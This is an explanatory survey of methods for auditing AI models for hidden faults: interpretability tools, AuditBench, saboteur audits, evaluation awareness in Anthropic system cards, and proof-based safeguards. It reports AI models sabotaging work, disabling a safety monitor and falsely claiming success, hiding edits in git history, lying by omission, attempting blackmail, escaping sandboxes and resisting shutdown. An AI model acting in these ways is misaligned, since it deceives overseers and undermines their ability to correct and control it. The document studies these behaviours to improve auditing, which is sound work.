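The five white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder and two forms of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The other two were the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the model into the words they would predict if they came from the last layer, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

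| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated text continuation | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated choice of the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated program that tests behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

No white-box tool matched the three automated black-box tools. Steering the models towards honesty made the agent worse at its job, because they often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. Autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

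How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models trained on conversations, they changed it by less than one percentage point. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

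The model in Anthropic's earlier hidden-objective audit may have been a favourable case for inspection, which may explain why interpretability mattered more there. It was trained on documents, a method that Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed, and white-box tools helped most on the models they trained this way.

### Clues that the agent could not use

One fault in AuditBench is a bias against AI regulation, which shows when someone asks about specific laws. For one model with this fault, the agent identified the bias in only one of 16 audits with chat alone. An autoencoder found features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and identified the bias in eight audits. It did so in 14 audits with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two automated black-box tools.

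Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output format of programming contests, which are closely related to the fault. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for this kind of cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can provide good evidence without making the audit more successful. They suggest the gap may narrow as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger model or a skilled person might have made better use of the same evidence. AuditBench's results may therefore understate what the tools make possible.

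In other ways the scores make the agent look better than it is. It gets credit for one correct guess even if the other nine are wrong, but in practice somebody would have to work out which guess to believe. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted fault, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

### An audit of saboteurs and sound models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested a shortened form of the company's audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three versions sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were benign. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour, and Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours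 to decide which models were saboteurs.

He classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that exactly three were saboteurs. The score alone is therefore weak evidence. The transcripts are much stronger evidence because they contain sabotage that anyone can check. In one, someone asks a model to fix a safety monitor that keeps crashing, and the model disables the monitor's checks and reports that the problem is solved.

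On its own, the automated tester caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the program lost this evidence when it averaged scores and wrote an overall summary. Even the benign versions behaved worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

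He did this without interpretability tools, working from what the models wrote and did. But these models had not learned to hide their sabotage from an audit. Treutlein and colleagues expect far more difficulty with a model whose sabotage always looks like an honest mistake, because no single transcript would reveal the sabotage. They also warn that a model might behave well whenever it recognises that it is being audited. Inspecting a model's internals would be most valuable in these cases, where a clean test result is hardest to interpret.

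### What finding nothing means

When an inspection tool points to a fault, auditors can usually test for it in the original model. If they suspect that a model recommends bottled water too often, they can ask it for advice and count the recommendations. One confirmed failure shows that a model doesn't always meet a requirement. If a search finds nothing, auditors have no equally simple way to check that result.

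Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the reason mathematically. Let φ(s) be the model's internal activity on an input s, and let p be a probe, meaning any tool that turns this activity into a reading. If two inputs give different readings,

p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)),

then the model's activity on them must differ, because the same activity would have given the same reading. But if the readings are equal, the activity may be the same or different.

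Suppose two neurons have activations of (2, 0) when a model processes a harmless request and (2, 1) when it processes a harmful one. A probe that measures only the first neuron gives 2 both times, so an auditor might miss the difference in the second neuron and conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the requests. Equal readings would prove equal activity only if the probe lost no information, and even then only for the part of the model it measures. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders do lose information, which is why the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku needed error nodes.

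Mahran's result follows almost directly from the definition of a function, so it is hard to dispute. It applies even when nobody has hidden anything, unlike the cryptographic limit that concerns ARC. But it shows only that a failed search can mislead, not how often this happens, and a very good probe might rarely miss anything important.

Positive findings have limits too. If an internal measurement differs between two inputs, the model distinguishes them, but it may do nothing harmful with that distinction. A feature labelled "deception" might be active because the input is a story about a liar. Mahran makes the same point about ability, that drawing a distinction is necessary for a task that depends on it but not sufficient. To establish a fault, auditors need to see the behaviour itself, or change the feature and observe the effect.

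The same theory contains an argument for inspection. A model that exactly imitates a weaker one gives the same outputs, so no test of its outputs can tell the two apart, but a probe might. More generally, a new tool lets auditors distinguish more only if it separates some pair of inputs that their existing tools do not. A tool with a low average score in AuditBench could still be valuable if it found faults that every other tool missed. Neither of the two faults that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in most detail is an example of this. Black-box tools found the bias against regulation slightly more often than any white-box tool did, and no white-box tool helped with the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers.

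How reassuring a clean audit should be can be worked out from the detection rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a certain kind of fault, and that an audit finds the fault with probability d when it is present and never accuses a sound model. The chance that a model which passes the audit still has the fault is

0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9).

If the detection rate d is 58%, the success rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean result reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. If d is 22%, the average over all tools on the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to 8%. For values of d within the interval from the hidden-objective audit, the chance after a clean result could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. A clean audit is therefore some evidence of reliability, but its strength depends on a detection rate that researchers can measure only on faults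 they planted.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model further on one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves unusually clear traces. They studied 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on seemingly unrelated text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. An AI agent with tools that turn these differences into words identified the purpose of the extra training much more successfully than agents that saw only the models' outputs.

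The traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and serves many aims. Minder and colleagues therefore suspect that planted faults are artificially easy to read, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training. Their method also needs a copy of the model from before the fault existed. If a fault develops gradually during a model's main training, there may be no such copy.

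Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a fault matters. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They trained 61 small models of about a billion parameters each, using seven methods. In one, they worked the quirk into the data for a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

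A quirk that appears more often might be easier to find for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. In most cases, a version's rate was within six percentage points of the more realistic version's. The researchers also checked that an investigator who saw only ordinary outputs could rarely identify the quirk, and they left out a group of submarine models whose ordinary outputs revealed it.

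They then tried four white-box methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refinement of it. For most quirks and methods, the easiest version to read was much easier than the hardest, though both behaved alike. The ranking of training methods by readability varied with the quirk and the tool. The most consistent pattern was that the more realistic version was often among the hardest to read. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. Autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

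This is the best evidence so far that success on planted faults may not carry over to real ones. It comes from very small models with trivial quirks, so the difference could be larger or smaller in a frontier model. Even the more realistic faults were planted, and nobody knows whether accidental ones would be equally hard to read.

Researchers who run these audits largely share the concern that planted faults may not be representative of those in real models, and Anthropic has warned of this. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a fault emerges more diffusely. They say that nobody knows which kind of training best reproduces the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, and they advise testing every tool on models trained in many ways. Treutlein and colleagues write that some techniques that made their saboteur models state their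 aims may work only because of how those models were trained.

Planted faults could also be harder to find than real ones in one respect. Researchers often train the model to deny a planted fault, whereas a fault that arises by accident may be in plain view. Anthropic's agents have found behaviour that nobody planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that Claude 4 models tend to drift into. The agent that found it also found seven of ten planted behaviours in test models. Researchers can't calculate such a score for Claude 4 itself, because nobody knows how many unplanted behaviours it has.

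## Internal inspection in decisions to release frontier models

Developers do not have a complete list of a model's faults when they decide whether to release it. Anthropic publishes much of the evidence behind its decisions in system cards, the long reports it releases with each new model. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that evidence has included examinations of the models' internals. The cards therefore show what inspection contributes when nobody planted the faults and a real release depends on the outcome.

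Anthropic inspects a model's internals as part of its alignment assessment, which tests for aims or habits that the developers did not intend. The assessment still relies mostly on observing the model's behavior. An automated audit tests the model in thousands of simulated situations, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes this audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test.

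### What the researchers found inside

Anthropic gave white-box analysis its own section in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of the model sometimes broke rules and covered it up. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered git, which records every change to a project's code, so that the edits would not appear in the history. According to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes, even when the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, contained no explicit sign of either.

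The model's tampering with the history was evident without interpretability tools. The features are evidence that it was hiding something rather than clumsily working around an obstacle, provided their labels are right. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 contains a similar finding. That model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic reports that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Such awareness matters when choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions are less likely to help a model that already knows an action is off limits than one that doesn't.

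Some faults can be found without inspecting a model's internals. While testing Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers told the model that it could use a search tool whose results the user would not see. They planted fake results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025) reports that the model sometimes lied by omission about the company. Anyone who compares the search results with the answer can see what is missing.

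Other internal findings would have been hard to reach from the outputs. The researchers derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who feel them, and steered Mythos Preview along these directions. According to hugobowne's summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, steering toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering toward negative ones made them rarer. Few people would have thought to test whether positive emotions make a model more destructive.

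The researchers also used a version of the model that they had trained to describe activations in words. This tool can make things up, so they relied on it mainly when the same idea came up at many positions in a text. A refinement, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes, adds a check. One model turns an activation h into a written description, and a second model tries to recover h from the description alone:

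h → description → rebuilt h.

Training favours descriptions that make the rebuilt list close to the original, so a description has to contain information about h. But it can still contain a false sentence if that sentence barely makes the rebuilt list less accurate, or if the second model has learnt to read it in an unusual way. Like other replacement networks, a natural language autoencoder can be accurate overall but wrong about the detail an auditor cares about.

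Inspection has still helped researchers explain strange behaviour they had already observed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says the descriptions helped its researchers find the training data responsible. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection.

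### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it can pass a behavioural audit and fail in real use. Models can tell tests from real use fairly well. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous paper on AI governance, cites an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this from transcripts with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

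Training seems to encourage this ability. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes trying to keep it out of a short training run. His team removed every example that mentioned being tested from the data used in an early stage, but such mentions still became more common as training went on. He expects the same at any company that trains models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts at tasks.

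A model may also suspect a test without writing so. To look for this, researchers can record activations on prompts that resemble tests and on prompts that resemble real use, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average h on test-like prompts) − (average h on realistic prompts).

The result, v, is a direction that should represent "this is a test". Suppose that two neurons average (3, 1) in tests and (1, 1) in real use, so v is (2, 0). If their values are (3, 2) during a test, subtracting v leaves (1, 2), which returns the first neuron to its real-use average. Researchers subtract v at every step while the model writes, then check whether the model behaves differently. They can also take the direction from a sparse autoencoder feature.

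When Anthropic's researchers suppressed such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often. In a later model, similar suppression reduced remarks about being tested but had little effect on misbehaviour. The blogger kingjinsight reports that suppression led to more deception in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic considered this result moderately concerning but released the model.

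An increase suggests that a model's good conduct in tests depends partly on recognising them, but there are other explanations. The direction may also represent something like general caution, so removing it would make any model less careful. Subtracting large directions can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so researchers need to compare the result with that of removing unrelated directions of the same size. Finding no change is ambiguous too, because the model may represent the test in more than one place. The later model still sometimes remarked that it was being tested, so the suppression was incomplete.

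In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach by studying "verbalizable" representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. It shows words that are in some sense present in the model's internal states, whether or not the model writes them.

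*Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (The Decoder) describes an experiment with a Spanish passage by García Márquez. After the researchers altered the representations the lens found, the model kept writing fluent Spanish but called the language French and named Victor Hugo as the author. The altered states evidently determined what the model could report about the text, while its ability to write Spanish did not depend on them.

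They also applied the lens to an older test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails and has the chance to blackmail a supervisor. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers disabled these cues, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. The Decoder concludes that the desired behaviour depends partly on recognising the test. This agrees with the suppression experiments on the same model. Because the two methods find the representation differently, a flaw in one tool is less likely to explain both results. But Sonnet 4.5 had been in use for about ten months by then, so the study played no part in the decision to release it.

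### How common the recognition is

According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic's white-box analysis indicated that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. Using the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic found signs of test awareness on audit transcripts even when the models almost never mentioned it, but on fewer than 1% of transcripts from real users. The tool therefore doesn't detect test awareness indiscriminately. The result also makes the audits less informative, because the models' internal state in a test often differs from their state in use.

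Later cards use a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum post by cheema, compares the results for four models. The table below shows these results beside figures for a separate test from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In that test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and counted how often they used files or passwords from outside it. The last column gives Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment.

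| Model (2026) | Transcripts where test awareness shaped a choice | Scenarios where the model reached outside the sandbox | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (July) | 32% | – | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 35% | 21% | Low |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 36% | 3.3% | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | 43% | 3.1% | Low |

The table gives some evidence that the newer models don't stay inside the sandbox only because they recognise the test. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, escapes fell by more than four-fifths while test awareness hardly changed. However, the two columns come from different sets of scenarios, so awareness in the sandbox could have risen more than the table shows.

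Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour. A calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, that it recognises a test in 43% of them, and that it never misbehaves when it does. Its rate of misbehaviour in the other transcripts is then

1% / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 1.75%.

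If a model recognizes tests at random, the audit understates the problem by less than a factor of two, which would worry few people. But the model may be most likely to recognize a test in the scenarios that would otherwise lead it to misbehave, because those tend to be the most contrived. If it recognizes 95% of them, the audit understates the problem by a factor of 20. Experiments that suppress the model's awareness of being tested could help to distinguish the two cases, but only if researchers run them on those scenarios and publish the size of the effect.

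*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another forum post, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the one under test, so their agreement may only reflect assumptions they share with it. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the alignment report on Opus 4.7, and the review was fairly critical, which is mildly reassuring.

### How much rests on internal evidence

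Anthropic sets out its overall argument in separate documents. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case about misalignment into eight claims. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and is unknown to the company. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Internal evidence is one part of the alignment assessment. Other claims concern the model's ability to act covertly and the safeguards that would limit the damage if it misbehaved.

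Much of this argument would still hold if all the interpretability work turned out to be mistaken. That makes the argument more robust, but it also makes an alarming internal finding less likely to change the conclusion.

Anthropic releases models so often that it now argues, as in the card for Mythos 5.2, by listing what has changed since the last report. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company accepts that the model's greater abilities weaken the support from the alignment assessment, but holds that the other evidence was more than sufficient. Thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that the company could dismiss one small change after another and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible.

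Internal evidence did not determine the most important decisions. *Overview*, by hugobowne, explains that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could break into computer systems. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which people discovered from the models' behavior. The internal finding that came closest to being a reason for delay was that deception rose in Opus 4.7 when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, but the model was still released.

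Inspection is a regular part of the process. Before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent on internal work, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to run about a dozen quick assessments. Among these, Jc-aiwiki lists attempts to make the model steal its own weights and a replay of a week of real coding requests. A day is enough to run existing tools, but working out what an unfamiliar feature means can take much longer.

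### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators have mostly worked without access to models' internals. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to study whether the model would speed up AI research (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access through the interface that customers' software uses. In its summary, METR explicitly excluded the question of whether the model has particular alignment properties. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

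The internal findings are therefore largely Anthropic's account of its own models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use, and that this is common across the industry. Simula also found Anthropic more forthcoming than OpenAI and Google about how it compares models and about test questions that had leaked into training data. Thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, likewise found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's. Other companies may inspect their models just as much, but if they publish less, outsiders have less to judge.

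Google DeepMind investigated one model's resistance to shutdown without needing to inspect its internals. The model was solving maths problems when it learnt that it would soon be shut down, and it interfered with the shutdown. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he had worried this might be a real drive for self-preservation. A colleague read the model's chain of thought and formed a simpler hypothesis, that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, the resistance fell to zero.

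This worked because the written reasoning was informative, which it isn't always. Nanda also described research in which models were asked whether one element had a larger atomic number than another, and then asked again with the elements swapped. They sometimes answered yes to both and gave plausible written reasons each time, without mentioning the order.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for relying on inspection in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. The long-term aim he describes is a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Developers would scan a model, use training to fix the problems, and scan it again. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability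 to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious in his forecast, saying he would bet strongly on a reliable scan of even very advanced models within five to ten years.

His main reason is that a deceptive model would avoid showing its deception in its behaviour. He compares testing for deception from outside to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it would be foolish to depend on it. His second reason is that people find ways to trick a model into giving dangerous help by trying them one at a time, whereas someone who could see how the model worked might be able to block those tricks systematically.

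By November 2026 there was no published evidence that Anthropic had reached the goal. Help Net Security lists interpretability as one of four kinds of evidence behind the judgment on Mythos 5.2, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. It also reports Anthropic's view that the model's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because the model often suspects it is being tested. A dependable scan would remove much of that difficulty, because auditors could look for faults without waiting for them to appear in the model's behaviour.

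Progress towards the goal is also hard to measure, because "most model problems" is a fraction of a total that nobody knows for a real model. Success rates on planted faults are a doubtful substitute for that fraction. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of that.

In Amodei's defence, the tools have improved quickly. When he wrote, researchers could trace a few answers by hand. A year and a half later, Anthropic was scoring internal readings on whole sets of audit transcripts before a release, and had found that a model could recognise a test without saying so, which reading its outputs would not have shown. But test awareness is only one problem, and researchers already knew to look for it, whereas the goal concerns problems that nobody has thought of yet.

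### Nanda's case for several imperfect layers

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, and believed that inspection was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he argued against that belief, and also against the weaker claim that inspection is a realistic route at all. He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but objects that people who point to those flaws seldom hold inspection to the same standard. The tools are inexact, and superposition makes it easy to miss things. Nobody can say how much of a model researchers must understand before they can safely conclude that it has no deceptive mechanism, because even if they understood 99% of it, the mechanism could be in the remaining 1%.

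He gave Wiblin an example of how easily researchers can misread an intervention. A team edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave train directions to Rome, as if the fact had changed. Later work showed that the edit had probably added a very strong new association without removing the old fact. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model's answer was Rome. The first experiment was sound as far as it went, but its result fitted two explanations and people had considered only one.

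Nanda concludes that no method, internal or behavioural, is likely to make safeguards against superintelligent systems highly reliable, a standard he loosely puts at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He recommends combining many imperfect methods, as slices of Swiss cheese cover one another's holes. Suppose that each check misses one faulty model in five. If the checks fail independently, two of them together miss

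0.2 × 0.2 = 4%,

and five miss about 0.03%, which would meet his standard. If they all fail on the same models, five checks are no better than one. Separately written programs turned out to share their failures, and the same could happen here. A model that recognises a test might fool the behavioural audit, the outside testers and the reviewers of its transcripts all at once.

That is a reason to include inspection among the layers. Its errors have different causes from those of the other checks, so it may catch a model that they miss, and it can sometimes reveal that the model recognised it was being tested. Nanda thinks that seeing 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be very helpful alongside other methods. He says he moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In practice this has meant starting with the simplest method that might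 work, as his team did with the shutdown. It also means using probes, small classifiers that look for one chosen concept in the activations, wherever they outperform elaborate tools such as sparse autoencoders.

A good objection to Nanda's even-handedness is that much of the evidence for behavioural methods comes from models that researchers altered for experiments, and nobody had trained those models very hard to seem trustworthy. Companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly and honest. This training acts directly on what a model writes and only indirectly on its internal states, so a product's internals may be a much better guide than its outputs. The unspoken test awareness in Claude models fits this prediction. Nanda accepted the point in principle, but answered that some behavioural methods should still work after such training, such as staging realistic opportunities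 to misbehave or editing a model's chain of thought so that it concludes nobody is testing the model.

The advantage could also disappear if developers started to train models until the internal readings looked good. Training would then select for good-looking readings, as it already does for outputs, and a clean result would be weaker evidence of reliability.

### Should explanation be a condition of use?

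Nanda and Amodei both want inspection to improve but disagree about how much it can. *The Open-Box Fallacy* considers a separate question, whether authorities should permit an AI system only once someone can explain its internals. The paper accepts what it calls the open-box principle, that knowing how a system works is useful evidence, but argues that it is a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition.

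It argues that permission should be given for specific uses, because AI ability varies so much between similar tasks. In a field experiment with management consultants, AI improved the speed and quality of work on many tasks. But on one complex task outside the system's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A hospital or a bank could not learn from a general explanation of the model whether its own task is within the system's abilities.

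The paper's other main argument is about people. Nobody asks for a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Medical authorities examine her, supervise her early work, limit what she may do, track her results, hear complaints and can take away her licence. The paper proposes similar checks for each use of an AI system:

- how much of the real use falls within the approved purpose
- whether someone can check the outputs
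- whether anyone monitors failures after release
- whether a named party is responsible
- whether the people affected can appeal
- whether there are agreed conditions for withdrawing the system

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A hospital system that meets every condition except monitoring would average 0.83 but score 0 overall, so it could not go into use. This would be a demanding rule. The paper cites a review of 692 AI-based medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

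The paper cites a clinical experiment to show that understanding a model does not guarantee control over it. There was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in the model's internal activity and how well the model's answers reflected it. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to repair models by editing their internals. But for an auditor, the result is evidence in favor of inspection, because inspection detected hazards that the model's answers did not show.

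Few people who work on frontier models defend the fallacy in its pure form. Amodei opposed requiring companies to inspect their models, at least for now, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred making them disclose how they use interpretability in testing. The paper concedes that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal.

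The comparison with surgeons is weakest for those aims. Tracking results works when failures show up gradually and people can stop after the first few. It works much less well if a system behaves properly until the stakes are high enough, or if the first serious failure cannot be undone. A surgeon's mistakes also affect one patient at a time, while every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copies may all fail in the same situation.

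Licences for particular uses would also come too late to prevent some of the harm that developers fear. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* rates catastrophic harm as less likely to come from outside customers' use of its models than from the company's own use. Staff give new models access to code and computing systems before any hospital or bank applies for a licence, so until then the developer has to rely on its own inspection, tests and restrictions on what the model can do.

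## Proofs about the whole system instead of the model's internals

Restrictions on what a model can do offer more protection if someone can prove that they hold. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general approach based on such proofs. They argued that some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's critical infrastructure, and should then have to meet standards at least as strict. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to supply evidence justifying high confidence that a system is safe.

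The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. A proof about a whole system can sometimes leave the network out entirely, whereas Katz and colleagues had to analyse the units inside each ACAS Xu network.

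### A heater controlled by an untrusted AI

Suppose that an AI controls the heater of a hot-water tank in a room at 20°C, and that the water must never be hotter than 80°C. Once a minute the AI chooses u, the number of degrees by which the heater will warm the water, from 0 to 10. The tank also loses heat to the room. If T is the current temperature, the world model is

next temperature = T + u − 0.1(T − 20) + d,

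where d stands for everything else that affects the water and is always between −1 and 1. In the worst case d is 1, and the next temperature is 0.9T + 3 + u. A small program sits between the AI and the heater and allows a request only if that figure is at most 80, which means

u ≤ 77 − 0.9T.

At 78°C, the program allows at most 6.8 degrees of heating. If the AI requests 8, the program switches the heater off for that minute. Switching it off is always safe, because even water at 80°C will be at 75°C or less a minute later. So if the water starts at or below 80°C, it will be at or below 80°C after the first minute and, by the same argument, after every later one.

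The proof holds whatever the AI outputs, even if the AI is trying to boil the tank or has a trillion weights that nobody has examined. People still have to trust the thermometer, the switch, the world model and the program that makes the comparison.

More complicated systems need longer proofs, and finding one may take an enormous search. Checking a proof is usually much easier. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, as long as it provides a certificate, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller and a world model together satisfy a specification. For the tank, the certificate is that water at or below 80°C stays at or below that temperature.

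A specification can also limit a probability. For example, it might require that an AI managing a power grid raise the chance of a blackout by at most one in a million compared with doing nothing.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

Dalrymple took these ideas to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, where he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", checkers like the one on the tank. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford,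 2025) describes nine British teams working on such guarantees.

In November 2025 Dalrymple stopped a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

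ARIA later also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that it made these changes because the programme had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and events had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper can't protect against people who can run the same AI without one. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

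In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and proving a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. By December ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

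By then ARIA had announced no finished system that works under a proved guarantee. The earlier projects had produced theory and mathematical models. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in drug supply chains, built models of those chains and begun working with industrial partners. The cybersecurity projects were due to run until November 2027, so it is too early to call them a failure. But ARIA has not yet shown that a powerful AI can do useful work in the physical world under a proved guarantee, which was the programme's founding claim. It also cancelled the funding round that would have pursued that claim furthest.

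### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody would soon obtain strong guarantees against the major threats from AI. He was responding to Dalrymple and colleagues and to a bolder paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, *Provably Safe Systems*.

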